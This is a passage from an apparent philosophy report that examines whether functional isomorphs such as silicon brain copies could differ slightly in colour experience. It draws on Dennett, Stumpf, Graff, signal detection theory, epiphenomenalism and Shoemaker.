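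Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that the system with the silicon cortex would not experience the apple as having turned blue, partly because it would have to remember how the apple looked before. They think it more plausible that a brain recalls a colour by reactivating some of the mechanisms it uses to see it than by retrieving a stored sample of the experience. On Chalmers's own view, experiences accompany physical states by law and are not themselves physical states, so a brain can't store them directly. If the reactivated mechanisms are now silicon, they produce blue. The system then sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple, so it doesn't seem to the system that the apple has changed colour.

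Another reason comes from a more drastic version of the thought experiment. Suppose that flipping the switch destroys the whole brain and instantly replaces it with a silicon isomorph. The new brain is in exactly the physical state it would be in if it had come into existence with no predecessor. A brain with no predecessor would not feel that its experience had just changed, and physically identical brains should have the same experiences, so the new brain does not feel this either. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the same holds when the switch exchanges only the visual cortex. In both cases, the earlier system's experience is not available to the later one.

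Chalmers could accept most of this and still find it absurd that her experience could change so much without her having any sense of it. The argument about memory makes this less puzzling. On that account, the subject is right that she sees blue now but wrong about what she saw a second ago, and most people would find that easier to accept than a mistake about what she sees now. But she was paying attention and her memory works normally, so it is still strange for her to make a mistake about colors as different as red and blue.

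In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, Hawthorne imagines a version of the case in which memory plays no role. Twin Fred's visual field is entirely red, except that over five minutes the right half sometimes turns blue. Someone has told him that this will happen and that he won't notice. After three minutes he attends to both halves together and judges, with some hesitation, that they have the same colour. He is right, since both are red at that moment. After four minutes he makes the same judgement, but the right half is then blue, so he is wrong. Memory can't explain this mistake, because both colours are in front of him at once.

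Hawthorne is criticising a theory about how people's concepts of their own experiences refer, and he thinks it far from clear that anyone could be in Twin Fred's position. Twin Fred is a physical duplicate of a man whose whole field stays red, which makes the case even stranger than one involving silicon. But a switch that exchanged only the tissue serving half of the visual field would raise the same difficulty for van Heuveln and colleagues, because their account of how people recall colours could not explain why the subject fails to notice that the two halves differ. They would have to rely on the more general point that nothing in her judgements depends on the difference.

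Slight differences are much easier to accept in this version. In a note, Hawthorne suggests that a milder version of the case may actually occur. If two colour chips can produce different experiences that a subject cannot discriminate, she will mistakenly judge that the experiences are exactly the same, even with both chips in plain view. Nobody would conclude that her experience was disconnected from her thinking. Whether experiences can differ in this way is controversial, but if they can, people already make mistakes of the same size as the one a slightly darker silicon red would involve. The silicon case would then be peculiar only in the reason for the mistake, since the two materials affect the rest of her brain in exactly the same way, whereas the two chips affect her eyes differently.

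### Whether noticing is itself a feeling

So far "noticing" has meant forming a judgement that can affect memory, speech and action. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, objects to this restriction because it also *feels like something* to notice. He is responding to a passage in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which Chalmers issued as a technical report in 1994 and published in a journal in 2012. Chalmers argues there that if noticing is functional, there is no room for the subject to notice the switch. If it is something else, he says, it would be a "thin event", since it could not change any processing in the system and the system could not mention it.

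Harnad sees no reason why the difference in experience should be slight. For all the thought experiment shows, flipping the switch could make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing without changing what the system does. Chalmers stipulates that the system's behaviour and internal processing stay the same, so the subject couldn't signal even a dramatic change. Her silence therefore isn't evidence that her feelings are the same.

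Harnad supports this with a comparison to movement. A computer simulation of the solar system can match the pattern of gravitational causes as closely as anyone likes, but nothing in it moves, and people can see that difference. If feeling also depends on a system's physical dynamics, two systems could have the same causal pattern but differ in feeling, and only the system itself would be in a position to observe the difference. Harnad says that a stipulation can't rule out such pairs, but he doesn't say he believes in them. The comparison fits a program running on an ordinary computer better than it fits Chalmers's original case, in which each chip takes over the causal role of a particular neuron in a living head.

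Harnad seems to misread the passage in one respect. Chalmers calls the *noticing* thin, because it would have no consequences, while Harnad answers as if he had called the *difference in feeling* thin. A great difference in feeling is compatible with a thin noticing of it. But Harnad's main point still stands, and his opponents face the awkward question of what a noticing with no consequences would be like. The subject would feel startled as the apple turned blue, but would not pause, look again or remember having been startled. Chalmers would answer, as he answered Searle, that such a system has no room for amazement. Harnad can say that he means only the feeling of amazement, though it is doubtful that much of what people call amazement would be left.

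Harnad's argument allows for differences in experience of every size by separating feeling from function altogether. Someone who believes only in small differences need only hold that feeling can vary slightly while function stays the same. An ordinary subject doesn't feel startled by a change below her threshold, so this view has no missing feeling to explain and doesn't need to posit a feeling of noticing that occurs without its usual effects.

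### Comparing now with before

Noticing a change over time means comparing the present with the past, so it depends on memory even when the change is large and the subject is attentive. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggests getting rid of the idea of a private inner object by assuming that it constantly changes, but that we don't notice because our memory constantly deceives us. If we would say and do all the same things under this assumption, the object seems to have no part in what our words mean. Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) quotes a related remark, in which Wittgenstein compares the private object to a thing in a box that nobody else can look into. The thing "cancels out, whatever it is", and the box might as well be empty.

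The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* defends an interpretation on which Wittgenstein denies that a sensation can fix its own identity independently of everything else. On this interpretation, even an itch is the sensation it is only because of a practice, which others could share, of expressing it, reacting to it and talking about it. The entry describes scepticism about memory as one of several contested readings of Wittgenstein's wider argument. On that reading, a person's sensations could be changing from minute to minute for all anyone knows. Some commentators who accepted this reading also thought that it made the argument unsound, since general doubts about memory would undermine public language as well.

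This argument applies to large differences as well as small ones. The person and her silicon copy share every practice to do with red, so a Wittgensteinian would say that there is nothing for a difference between their experiences of red to consist in, whether they differ by one shade or as much as red differs from blue. Anyone persuaded by this will think that talk of small differences is meaningless rather than that such differences are unlikely. This objection is more radical than Chalmers's, because he grants that isomorphs with different experiences are intelligible. It also requires giving up the idea that a person's sensation of red has a character of its own that she could be right or wrong to call the same as yesterday's.

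Dennett illustrates the problem of memory with a series of cases. In one, someone wakes up to find that grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. Surgeons might have inverted her colour experience during the night, perhaps by rewiring her optic nerves. Or they might have left these pathways alone and inverted the links by which she compares today's colours with those she remembers, in which case her colour experience is the same as ever and only her sense of what is normal has changed. She would be equally astonished either way, and can't tell by introspection which operation she has had. So even when someone notices a change, she may be wrong about whether her experience is what changed.

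His best-known example is about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee constant. After six years, neither of them likes it any more. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed but the coffee tastes different to him, probably because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the processing of their signals.

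Either man could be mistaken. Chase's taste experiences might have shifted imperceptibly over the years while his standards stayed the same, or both might have shifted a little. Sanborn might be misremembering how the coffee used to taste, as people who return to a childhood classroom find the desks smaller than they remember. Outside tests can help assess the extreme possibilities. If Chase can't recognize a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after first trying it, we have little reason to trust what he says about six years ago. An abnormality early in Sanborn's taste pathways would support his story.

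But Dennett thinks such tests will not settle the matter when the effects are relatively small. Behaviour depends on both how the coffee tastes and how the taster reacts to that taste. A large change in either might show up indirectly, but a slight shift in taste together with a slight shift in standards would look the same as a somewhat larger shift in standards alone. The taster's own opinion cannot settle the matter either, because it also depends on both.

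Dennett goes further with a case in which surgeons invert Chase's taste connections. Chase gradually adapts until he again calls sugar sweet and behaves exactly as he did before the operation. His tastes may still be inverted, with his memories of how things used to taste adjusted to match. Or the adjustment may happen earlier, so that sugar tastes as it used to. Dennett argues that we could not decide between these explanations even if we knew everything about Chase's physiology, because we still would not know whether to place the taste before or after the comparison with memory. He concludes that nothing has the special properties that philosophers have traditionally attributed to qualia, such as being directly known to the person who has them.

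The cases are a convincing argument that people can be wrong about how their present experiences compare with past ones. They are a less convincing argument that there is no fact about how the coffee tastes, since there are many facts about the past that no test will ever recover. Dennett would answer that a taste, unlike a lost fact about the past, is supposed to be something its owner knows intimately. But this answer is less effective against slight differences, because someone can know her experiences well without knowing them in every detail, and the broad sense of "qualia" does not require more than that.

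The case of Chase and Sanborn also shows how a large change can go unnoticed when it happens in small steps. Sanborn admits that he detects no change from day to day, but he thinks the total change over six years is large enough to have spoiled the coffee for him. Similarly, each step in the series of ten replacements was too small to notice, yet the experiences at the two ends might still differ appreciably. But Sanborn is not a functional isomorph of his younger self. He used to like the coffee and now he doesn't, so something in his functional organization has changed, and the dispute is about where. In the silicon case the functional organization has not changed, so there is no new dislike of the coffee that could lead anyone to suspect a change in experience.

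### Whether experience might be drifting all the time

Memory also matters to the worry that qualia might already be dancing in ordinary brains, whose molecules change constantly. Chalmers raises this worry about large changes in experience. He sees no principled reason why silicon should make a difference to experience when the molecular changes do not, and he thinks the only principled place to draw a line is at functional organization.

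The worry is serious for large changes. Someone who accepted that they could go unnoticed would have no good reason to think that the sky had looked the same colour to her from one minute to the next. Even a clear memory that it had would be no evidence, because if van Heuveln and colleagues are right, her brain would reconstruct the earlier blue using whatever produces her experience of blue now. Wittgenstein's assumption about the constantly changing object might then be true, which is a major drawback of rejecting Chalmers's principle.

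Whether small changes could escape attention and memory depends on whether they add up. If each molecular change moved her experience by a tenth of the noticing threshold *t* in a random direction, starting from where the last change left it, then after *N* changes her experience would typically be about √*N* × *t*/10 from where it began. After ten thousand changes, that would be about ten thresholds. Such drift would soon bring back the worry about large changes.

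But there is no reason for small differences to accumulate in this way. On the simplest view that allows them, how red looks depends on functional organization and on what the brain consists of *at the time*. If *D* is the greatest difference that material can make with organization held fixed, then her experiences of red at any two times, in corresponding functional states, differ by no more than *D*, however many molecules her brain has exchanged in between. If replacing all her neurons with silicon would darken red by less than a shade, replacing some proteins with others of the same kind presumably does far less. Her experience would fluctuate slightly around a stable value and would not drift.

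This result is uncomfortable if *D* is as large as the circuit-switching argument permits when colour experience depends evenly on the whole brain. A difference of several thresholds could then build up over the years without her noticing, as Sanborn's might have. The difference would be limited, but she would be wrong to say that ripe tomatoes look exactly as they did when she was twenty. If *D* is less than one threshold, she gives up only the claim that her experience has stayed the same to a precision finer than she could ever detect. She had little basis for that claim anyway, because people remember exact shades poorly.

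Someone who believes in small differences in experience can also agree with Chalmers that it would be unprincipled to say that silicon affects experience but changes within neurons don't. She can say that every physical difference of the relevant kind has some effect, and that the effects of changes in a healthy brain are extremely slight. Nobody's memory of a constant red is evidence for or against her view, since the memory would be the same either way.

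## Whether experiences can differ by less than anyone can notice

Chalmers describes nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, and assumes that neighbouring shades can feel different to someone who can't tell them apart. This is easy to doubt, because how an experience feels seems to be a matter of how it seems to the person who has it. If two experiences seem exactly alike to her however carefully she compares them, it is hard to say how they could feel different. If they can't, the smallest differences between isomorphs are ruled out by definition, and nobody needs to dismiss them as arbitrary. A larger difference made up of such steps would also be ruled out, because each step would add nothing to it.

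A well-known argument about matching colours gives good reason to think that people have experiences that differ by less than they can notice. But the argument depends on a feature of everyday cases that isomorphs lack, so it gives less support than one might expect to the claim that isomorphs' experiences differ slightly.

### The matching argument

Morrison, in *Triangulating How Things Look* (2015), describes a man called Jonah choosing red paint for his kitchen cabinets. Jonah compares three paint chips, A, B and C, two at a time against a white background. He can't tell A from B, or B from C, so he concludes that all three have the same paint. Then he compares A with C and sees that they differ.

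The argument about Jonah's experiences has six premises:

1. Jonah can't tell A from B.
2. He can't tell B from C.
3. He can tell A from C.
4. Each chip gives him the same colour experience whichever chip is next to it.
5. If he can tell two chips apart by looking, his experiences of them differ.
6. Exact sameness is transitive. If A's experience is exactly like B's, and B's is exactly like C's, then A's is exactly like C's.

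Suppose chips that Jonah can't tell apart always give him exactly the same experience. Then A's experience is the same as B's and B's is the same as C's, so A's is the same as C's. But he can tell A from C, so those experiences differ. The supposition must therefore be false, and either A and B or B and C give him different experiences, although he can't tell them apart. This argument doesn't show which pair it is or how large the difference is.

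Philosophers often use a longer series, such as thirty patches that run from red to orange in steps too small to see. Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, points out that if such a series is possible, so is one with only three members: the first patch, the earliest patch that looks different from it, and the patch just before that one. These three are related in the same way as Jonah's chips. Speaks adds that although many people find the long series obviously possible, it is not intuitively obvious that three experiences could be related like this.

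In a passage that Kistler (2011) quotes, David Armstrong stated the argument using samples of cloth and insisted that exact similarity in a given respect is transitive as a matter of logic. He took the argument as a reason to doubt that people have inner sensory items with definite qualities at all, not as evidence that experiences differ unnoticeably. Someone who is sure that experiences are exactly as they seem can therefore keep that view, but only by giving up the common belief that people have such items.

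### Stumpf's tones and James's objection

The German psychologist Carl Stumpf had used the argument to support unnoticed differences long before, in *Tonpsychologie* (1883). He asks whether people can be wrong about their sensations as well as about the things that cause them. He thinks they obviously can when they name a sensation. Someone who mistakes the note C for a D on one occasion and recognizes it on another has heard the same note both times. The dispute is about cases in which someone compares two sensations with full attention.

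Stumpf imagines all the tones from the lowest audible one to the highest, spaced so closely that even the most practised listeners can't tell any tone from the next. If an unnoticed difference were no difference, every tone would sound the same as its neighbour, and people could hear only one tone. He concludes that there are two thresholds. A difference between two stimuli must be large enough to produce a difference in sensation, and that difference must be large enough for the listener to notice. He also observes that greater attention reveals smaller differences, but isn't guaranteed to reveal them all.

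Stumpf rejected the idea of unconscious sensations as vigorous as conscious ones, which he considered a kind of psychological mythology. He also thought that whether an unnoticed difference counts as unconscious depends on how one defines consciousness. So his view resembles the one that Chalmers finds arbitrary, on which people can be slightly but not wildly wrong about their experiences.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James warns against the "psychologist's fallacy" of assuming that an earlier, cruder state of mind must already have contained whatever a later, more discerning one reveals. James would say that someone who learns to hear the separate notes in a chord has a new experience of the same chord, rather than uncovering parts that her old experience already had.

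This is a good objection to hidden *components* of an experience, but Stumpf's argument about tones doesn't require any. The difference between two tones is a relation between two sensations. Each sensation can be exactly as it feels while the listener misjudges how they compare. James says that no two sensations are identical "in scientific rigor" and that people call sensations identical when they perceive no difference between them, so he seems to concede what Stumpf's argument requires.

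### Ways to resist the argument

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Nelson Goodman proposed that two qualia are identical only if every quale that matches one also matches the other. By this test, Jonah's experiences of A and B differ because C matches B but not A. Jonah could therefore discover the difference indirectly, by finding a third chip that he can distinguish from only one of A and B.

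Michael Dummett objected that Goodman's test makes experience absurdly precise. In Morrison's version of the objection, a woman with poor eyesight can't distinguish positions less than a millimetre apart. For any two positions a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) apart, some third position is just under a millimetre from one and just over a millimetre from the other, so the test implies that her experiences of the two positions differ. This is hard to believe, but the matching argument doesn't require such precision. If experiences of red came in steps, and people could notice a difference of two steps but not of one, chips at steps 1, 2 and 3 would give the same results as Jonah's. The smallest difference in experience would then be half the smallest difference he can notice.

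Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton rejected the fourth premise in 1973. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, explains Jackson's later reply. B may look one way next to A and another way next to C, so the two comparisons have no common middle term. Diana Raffman has also argued that the look of a patch depends on its context. This may well be true, but it replaces an unnoticed difference between two chips with an unnoticed change in the look of one. If chips that match always look exactly the same, at least one of the three must change its look between comparisons. Jonah could keep B in view while he exchanged A for C, and he would normally notice no change.

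Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) thought we have no good reason to believe that a series like Jonah's exists, if "matching" means looking the same. In *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (Fara 2001), she defends the truism that if two things look the same and one of them looks red, so does the other. If each of the thirty patches looked the same as the next, this truism would imply that the orange patch at the end looks red.

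Graff also uses Dummett's idea of an observer with very coarse vision. Suppose he can't distinguish positions of a clock hand that are less than 90 degrees apart, and three translucent hands, colored red, yellow and blue, point to twelve, two and four o'clock respectively. If the yellow hand really looked to be in the same position as each of the others, he would see it merge with the red hand into orange in one place and with the blue hand into green in another, so it would look to be in two places at once. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible and that ordinary people, who would differ from him only in degree, are not like this either.

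But Graff must then explain why people can't tell neighbouring patches apart. She says the patches may look different without people noticing. An hour hand may appear to move, but too slightly and slowly for anyone to notice. A friend's lightened hair may look different all day, though no one notices until she mentions it. Graff says the distinction between looking different and being noticed is not ad hoc, because people already use it in cases like these. She suggests that a smooth spectrum might look like a million thin stripes, each slightly different from the next. So although she denies that matching patches form the kind of series others describe, her alternative allows experiences to differ by less than anyone can notice.

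Her critics defend the older description. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, support Crispin Wright's proof that unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, point out that three neighbouring patches can all look red even if the first and third look different, so Graff's truism about looking red doesn't rule out every series like Jonah's. They also suggest that, through the normal workings of perception, a change in an object may have no effect on experience if it is smaller than some critical amount. If the object changes by three-quarters of that amount and then by another three-quarters, it can look different at the end even though neither change affected the experience. This is hard to accept as an account of exactly what the experience is like, because if neither change affected the experience, it should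 be the same at the end as at the start.

In *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, Deutsch (2005) avoids that problem by rejecting the sixth premise. He concludes from series of colour patches that having the same phenomenal character, or feeling the same, is not a transitive relation. This blocks the inference to unnoticed differences. But if the character of an experience is a matter of its phenomenal properties, as Farkas understands it in *Indiscriminability and sameness of appearance*, exact sameness of character should be as transitive as exact sameness of weight. A non-transitive relation sounds more like close resemblance, which is compatible with a small difference.

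The fifth premise may be the weakest. Ned Block observes that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches, while people can tell many thousands apart (*The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, 2015, section *Just noticeable differences*). Each of these thousands seems to them to feel different, but Block asks whether fine discrimination misleads people about how precise their perception is. Perhaps Jonah sees a contrast between A and C when they are side by side, although neither chip alone gives him an experience with so exact a shade. Benj Hellie argued in 2005 that colour experience represents colours inexactly, and *Modeling Mental Qualities* (Lee 2021) argues that the usual way of representing experienced qualities, as points in a space, leaves out how precise they are. If an experience of red is more like a smudge than a point, there may be no fact about whether the copy's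 red is a hundredth of a shade darker. But two smudges can still have slightly different positions, so imprecision makes very small differences less definite without ruling them out.

None of these replies makes unnoticed differences unintelligible. Most allow such differences in some form, and the two that reject them require either an unusual notion of sameness or experiences much coarser than people take theirs to be. It would therefore be hasty to rule out the copy's slightly darker red by definition.

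### What a threshold measures

The matching argument wrongly treats "can't tell apart" as a yes-or-no matter. James reports that when the difference between two sensations is near the limit, people notice it at one moment and miss it at the next. Finding someone's threshold therefore requires averaging many judgements. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of how sensations depend on stimuli, recorded 24,576 judgements to measure how well he could tell weights apart.

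*Signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of how people make such judgements, attributes much of this inconsistency to noise. Random variation arises at nearly every stage of the visual system, from the receptors in the eye to the cortex, so the same chip produces slightly different internal responses each time. Suppose a subject sees two chips and must say which is darker. In the simplest model, each chip produces a response drawn from a bell curve, the two curves have the same spread, and she chooses the chip with the higher "darkness" response. If *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, then

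probability of a correct answer = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. When the chips are physically identical, *d′* is 0 and she is right half the time by luck. As the difference between them grows, her accuracy rises smoothly towards 100 percent. There is no point at which she suddenly becomes able to see it. Researchers choose a level of accuracy, often 75 percent, and call the difference that produces it the threshold.

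This makes Jonah's series easy to construct. Suppose he picks the darker chip 65 percent of the time when comparing A with B, and again when comparing B with C. On the model, he will pick the darker of A and C about 78 percent of the time. With a threshold of 75 percent, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C.

A difference far below the threshold still affects the subject's answers. If she gets a pair right 52 percent of the time, the two curves are about 0.07 standard deviations apart, roughly a thirteenth of the distance that gives 75 percent. On a single trial, the chips look identical to her and she feels that she is guessing. But in 4,900 trials she would be right about 2,548 times, 98 more than expected from pure guessing. Chance alone seldom produces an excess that large, since the standard deviation of the number of correct guesses over that many trials is 35.

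The number of trials needed grows very quickly as accuracy approaches 50 percent. The figures below give an 80 percent chance of detecting the subject's sensitivity with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level:

| True accuracy | Approximate number of trials needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 50.1% | 2 million |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Morrison makes a similar point about someone who tosses coins to find out which are biased. The closer a coin is to fair, the more tosses she needs. He uses this to argue against the claim that Jonah can always find out how two chips look by comparing them with a third. However long Jonah has, some chips will be too similar for him to do this reliably in that time. But for any given pair whose difference affects his answers at all, enough trials would reveal that effect.

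It is less certain that the trials would reveal a difference in *experience*. Stumpf's contemporary G. E. Müller explained inconsistent judgements by fluctuations in the sensations themselves, whereas Stumpf thought that distractions more often affected the judgement while the sensation stayed the same. Morrison partly sides with Müller, holding that colour qualia constantly flicker, but he allows that noise might not interfere with people's access to their own qualia. It is also possible that the two chips in the 52 percent case give exactly the same experience, and that the slight advantage comes from unconscious processing. So the test establishes that the subject's visual system responds to the difference between the chips. It is plausible to infer that her experience differs too, since such small steps eventually add up to a difference she can see.

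### Differences that leave no trace in any number of trials

Writers on matching and thresholds are concerned with ordinary perceivers, and none of those discussed here applies these ideas to functional isomorphs. Doing so suggests an important difference between the two cases, though the argument that follows is this report's own inference from the definitions.

Suppose a woman has Chalmers's switch in her head, and silicon makes red look slightly darker to her. She looks at the same apple twice, once with the neural circuit in control and once with the silicon one, in random order. She then says which time the red looked darker, and the right answer is always the silicon viewing. But the process that produces her answer follows the same pattern in either order, so the order can't affect whether she picks the first viewing or the second. On average she will be right half the time, however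 many trials she does. Noise doesn't change this, because a functional isomorph of a noisy system must also match the probability of each state following another. If the silicon circuit were noisier than the neural one, a long test might detect the extra noise, but then the two wouldn't be isomorphs.

An everyday difference below the threshold, such as the one in the 52 percent pair, affects judgement too faintly to show on one occasion. A difference between isomorphs has no effect on judgement at all, so it is inaccessible in principle. Goodman's indirect method can't detect it either, because the subject would make the same comparisons with the same results whichever circuit was in control. No third sample could therefore match the neural red and fail to match the silicon one.

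The matching argument doesn't work for isomorphs either. It needs a series whose ends the subject can tell apart, since otherwise the transitivity of sameness creates no conflict. Stumpf could infer unnoticed differences between neighbouring tones because his listeners could hear that distant tones differed. But in Chalmers's series of replacements, each system would judge every red exactly as the others do, so there would be no mismatch in judgement even between the person and the complete silicon copy. The simplest explanation is that the experiences are all the same.

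Everyday cases therefore give only limited support to the idea of small differences in experience between isomorphs. They help answer the objection that a difference too slight to notice is a contradiction, and they make it plausible that people's judgements about their experience have limited precision. They don't show that experience can vary while every disposition to judge stays the same.

A believer in small differences can reply that the statistical traces are better evidence about causes than about experience. The chips in the 52 percent pair affect the subject's eyes differently, which is enough to explain her slight success. If the material of her visual cortex also affected how red feels, there would be no reason to expect that effect to show up in her answers. This reply is fair, and it means the lack of a trace isn't evidence against the darker red. But it also means the small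 differences people ordinarily fail to notice don't support the believer's view, which needs other support, such as a theory on which experience depends on what a brain is made of.

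## Epiphenomenal, idle and hidden: three ways to make no difference

A difference in experience that leaves no trace in any number of trials seems to do nothing, but "doing nothing" can mean at least three things. Some philosophers hold that one of them is true of every experience. Chalmers takes that view seriously, which limits how far he can dismiss small differences for doing nothing.

### Three notions that come apart

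A property is *epiphenomenal* if it has no physical effects. William Robinson's *Epiphenomenalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1999) notes that T. H. Huxley compared mental events to a steam engine's whistle, which does nothing to move the train. The comparison is loose because the whistle still has a physical effect, since it disturbs the air.

A property is *functionally idle* if it makes no difference to functional organization, though it may have other physical effects. A silicon copy of a brain would presumably differ from the original in weight and heat output. These differences would be functionally idle as long as each component still responded to the others in the same way.

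Shiller, in *Hidden Qualia*, calls qualia *hidden* if introspection does not dispose their owner to form or change any belief about them. He points out that epiphenomenal qualia are not automatically hidden. Beliefs can correlate with qualia that do not cause them if both share a common cause, as a falling barometer and an approaching storm do. Hidden qualia can also have physical effects. For example, if the cerebellum produced experiences that helped people stay upright, and people could form no beliefs about them, those experiences would be hidden but not idle.

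| Example | Physical effects? | Difference to functional organization? | Do introspective beliefs keep in step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pain, if epiphenomenalism is true | None | None | Yes |
| An experience in the cerebellum that helps with balance | Yes | Yes | No |
| The difference between a person's red and her silicon copy's | Perhaps | None | No |

Only the difference between the two reds is hidden from introspection, since the copy readily believes that it is experiencing red. That difference is functionally idle by definition, because the two systems are functional isomorphs, but it is epiphenomenal only if experiences have no physical effects. If the darker red is a physical property of the chips, it might warm them slightly or have other effects that don't change which state follows which.

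### The case for epiphenomenal qualia

Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) is the best-known modern defence of the view that qualia have no physical effects. Jackson thought someone could know everything physical about a living brain, including the functional role of its states, and still not know about the itchiness of itches or the taste of a lemon. His main example is Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. If she does, there is more to experience than the physical facts.

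The other half of the case comes from physiology. Muscles contract because nerve cells release chemicals, and nerve cells fire because of other nerve cells and the senses. Nothing nonphysical seems necessary to explain this sequence. Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, adds that a novelist could describe two seconds of experience in a few pages, whereas even reporting that experience takes millions of events at the junctions between neurons. He doubts that something as simple as the pink of an afterimage could coordinate them all. This argument seems weaker than the appeal to physiology, because simple causes, such as dropping a jar of marbles, often have complicated effects.

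Jackson argues that events in the brain cause both the pain of a burn and the movement of pulling away from the fire, even though it may seem obvious that the pain causes the movement. Robinson observes that someone who touches a hot stove pulls away *before* feeling the pain, so at least in that case the pain isn't needed. Jackson also argues that useless qualia could have evolved, because evolution produces by-products. A polar bear's coat is heavy because it is warm, and the weight does the bear no good. Even if qualia don't cause behaviour, people can still infer that others have them, just as someone who reads a story in one newspaper can infer that other newspapers have printed it too.

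Jackson allowed that qualia might affect other mental states, but not anything physical. A slightly duller headache might then cause slightly less distress, even if the sufferer complained just as much. He later changed his mind about Mary, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he holds that one could in principle deduce the redness of people's reds from enough information about the physical nature of the world. By itself, this does not settle the silicon case, because a system's physical nature includes its material as well as its organization.

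Jaegwon Kim thought that only part of experience has no physical effects. *Position* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) cites him for the claim that raw feels, such as the redness of red, resist functional explanation. Kim believed that functional roles can account for thoughts and desires, and even for the similarities and differences among a person's qualia, which affect how she sorts and compares things. He thought functional roles leave out what each quale is like in itself, and that this residue has no causal power. If silicon darkened every colour by the same slight amount, the colours experienced by a person's silicon copy would still resemble and differ from one another almost exactly as the person's do. Almost all of the difference between the two would therefore lie in Kim's residue.

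### Whether people could know about powerless experiences

The most serious objection to epiphenomenalism is that it undermines itself. If a pain has no physical effects, it doesn't cause the person who feels it to say "I am in terrible pain", and she would apparently say so even without the pain. A creature with no experiences could also recite every argument for epiphenomenalism. It is then hard to see how anyone could know that they have experiences, or have any reason to believe the theory.

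Robinson denies that a pain must cause anything for the person in pain to know about it. Suppose that pains do have physical effects. A pain would then cause one brain event, which would cause another, and so on until the person spoke. The later events would be several steps removed from the pain, but Robinson thinks they would still be a source of knowledge because they would not be happening unless the pain had recently happened. An epiphenomenalist can say this too, because on that view the brain event that starts the chain leading to speech also causes the pain.

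This reply depends on a law that connects the brain event with the pain, and Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that an epiphenomenalist can have no evidence for such laws. Even if she knows what she is feeling now, she needs memory to establish that pains regularly accompany certain brain events, and her memories would be the same if the earlier pains had never occurred. This is like the worry that experience might be drifting unnoticed, and seems about as hard to dismiss.

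In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers rejects the idea that people know about their experiences only through a reliable connection. A reliable connection can always fail, so it alone could not make people certain that they are conscious, and he thinks they are certain. He says that *having* an experience justifies the belief that one is having it, and he calls this direct relation to experience *acquaintance*. Chalmers sees no problem in a twin without experiences forming the same belief, because the twin would lack a conscious person's evidence. He also anticipates the charge that acquaintance is an ad hoc invention to save his theory, and answers that many philosophers already thought knowledge of experience was special, for reasons unconnected with epiphenomenalism.

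But acquaintance can't justify every true belief about experience. Shiller illustrates an objection from Ernest Sosa with a grid of dots in various greys. If none of the dots has a certain shade, someone who glances at the grid and guesses that the shade is missing is right about her experience, but she isn't justified until she has surveyed the dots. So being acquainted with a shade isn't enough for knowing exactly how it compares with others.

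Chalmers later proposed a narrower account, which relies on *direct phenomenal concepts*, each of which contains the experience it refers to. When a woman attends to the red of an apple and thinks "I am having *this* experience", her experience of red is part of her thought, so the thought can't be wrong. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers says he made a mistake in his book by answering the objection without relying on this close connection between experience and belief.

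On the narrower account, when the silicon copy attends to its darker red and thinks "I am having *this* experience", it is right, just as the person is right about her lighter red. The same functional process produces both thoughts, but each is about a different shade. So a difference in experience, whether slight or large, need not make either of them wrong about their current experience. They could go wrong only in comparing experiences, for example if the copy thought its red was exactly like the person's.

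Robinson's account leaves less room for precise knowledge of experience. Suppose the woman with Chalmers's switch in her head reports the exact shade of the apple. She would give the same report whichever circuit was in control, so the report doesn't depend on which of the two shades she experiences. She still knows that she is experiencing red. She doesn't know which of two nearly identical reds it is, but most people would hardly miss that knowledge.

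### Shoemaker against absent qualia

Sydney Shoemaker used the connection between qualia and knowledge to argue that absent qualia are impossible. Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, was answering Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that people in the same functional state might have slightly or even grossly different qualia, or that one of them might have none. His argument against absent qualia runs roughly as follows:

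1. Pain tends to make people believe that they are in a state that feels a certain way.
2. A state with the same functional role but no feeling would produce the same belief and the same behaviour.
3. If such a state were possible, the feeling of a pain would make no difference to what the pain causes.
4. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to what a state causes.
5. People do know that their pains have a feeling.
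6. So a state with the same functional role but no feeling is impossible.

Shoemaker relies on a causal theory of knowledge and does not claim that statements nobody can test are meaningless. On this theory, people can know about something only if it has suitable effects on them, so Chalmers and Robinson would reject the fourth step.

He is much more tolerant of inverted qualia. He thinks a functional definition can specify what it is for two experiences to be alike or different, but can't specify which particular quale someone has. Two people could therefore have systematically different experiences of colour. To support this possibility, he divides the spectrum into six bands and imagines one person, George, whose colour experience changes in three stages. The two outermost bands trade places first, then the next two, and finally the middle two. George reports each change, and his behaviour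 supports his reports, because he starts confusing some shades he used to tell apart and easily distinguishes others he used to confuse. By the end, he judges similarity between colours as he did at the beginning, but every colour looks the way its opposite used to look.

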